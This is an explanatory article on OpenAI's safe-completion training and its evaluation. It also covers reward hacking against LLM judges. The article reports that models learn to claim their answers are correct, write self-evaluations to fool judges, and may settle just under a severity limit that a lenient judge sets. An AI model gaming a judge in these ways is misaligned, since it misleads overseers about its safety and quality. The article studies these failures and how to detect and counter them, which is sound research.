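The second row shows a weakness of the formula. Yuan and colleagues aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets the model give up some safety for more helpfulness. Suppose an answer's detail d can range from 0 to 1, its helpfulness is 0.4 + 0.6·d, and the policy permits detail up to 0.5. If the safety score falls from 1 at a rate of 2 per unit of detail beyond that limit, the answer with the highest reward stays exactly at the limit. If the rate is only 0.5,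 the answer with the highest reward has a detail of 0.92 and a safety score of 0.79.

In general, the safety score has to fall faster, in percentage terms, than helpfulness rises. In this example, any slope above 0.86 is enough. The linear speeding penalty on the motorway had a similar minimum slope. A judge that scores borderline violations too leniently can therefore train the model to commit them, even if it ranks every answer correctly.

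### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one for refusals and one for safe completions. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, but those two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and an automatic grader that applied OpenAI's own policy.

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use requests, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious requests also scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that increase probably comes from better refusals, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with suitable alternatives scores up to 3.

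Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair differed in the same direction.

OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 |
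|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answers judged more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training than with refusal training. Their ratings are stronger evidence than the automatic scores because the reviewers applied their own standards.

The controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded safety score, since the safe-completion model was also trained on different examples and rewarded for helpful refusals. Training another model the same way, but with a safety score of only 0 or 1, would show how much the grading contributes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead separates helpful refusals from grading, by making refusals more constructive while keeping the line between answering and refusing.

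### Pleasing the judge

The main objection to a graded safety score is that it comes from a judge that can be wrong. The model may learn what the judge likes instead of what is safe, or learn to stay just below the level of severity that costs it reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

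judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes everything that raises the score without improving the answer, such as needless length, flattery or a claim to have checked the work. Reward hacking occurs when training increases this bias instead of the answer's quality.

Group-relative training cancels a bias that all answers share, but it can amplify one that differs between them. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but one ends with a claim that it is correct. If the judge scores that answer 0.1 higher, its advantage is 2.65, and the model learns to add such claims.

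*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model scores, gained points by claiming that their answers were correct. When a judge regraded the answers with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The original judge had also often given full marks to every answer in a group. In those cases the graded score did not distinguish between the answers, just as a fixed penalty applied to all of them would not.

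*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used GRPO to train models on medical and scientific questions. During training, both the training judge and a stronger judge scored the models' answers to new kinds of questions. The two sets of scores rose together at first and then diverged, which means the model was raising its score from the training judge without writing better answers. The paper proposes removing a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list of criteria. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best and hardly lowered the reward on the training task.

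Other remedies change the judge or its instructions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and researchers have combined several reward models so that they share fewer errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and researchers then added criteria that target such tricks.

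These experiments graded quality, not safety, so they show that models can exploit judges that give graded scores, but not that OpenAI's model did. OpenAI's outside reviewers had no role in the reward and still rated the safe-completion models slightly safer, which provides a partial check.

The severity boundary also depends on the judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested several models that rate signs of reward hacking from 0 to 10, and found that they use different parts of the scale. A 6 from one judge may mean the same as a 3 from another. Each judge therefore needed its own threshold in each training environment, set to wrongly flag about 5% of honest answers. A developer who replaces the judge but keeps the old threshold could move the boundary without noticing.

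A footnote in the OpenAI paper contains the closest sign that a model might settle near a severity boundary. On malicious requests for help with illegal acts, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal model, and Yuan and colleagues think the extra unsafe answers were probably less harmful. A reward that penalises mild violations lightly could produce this pattern, but so could mistakes by a model that tries to help more often.

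The outside reviewers' ratings moved from "unsafe" and "borderline unsafe" towards the safe end of the scale, which is some evidence against a cluster at the boundary. However, the safe end includes "borderline safe", and a model that had learned to stay just inside the limit would also get that rating.
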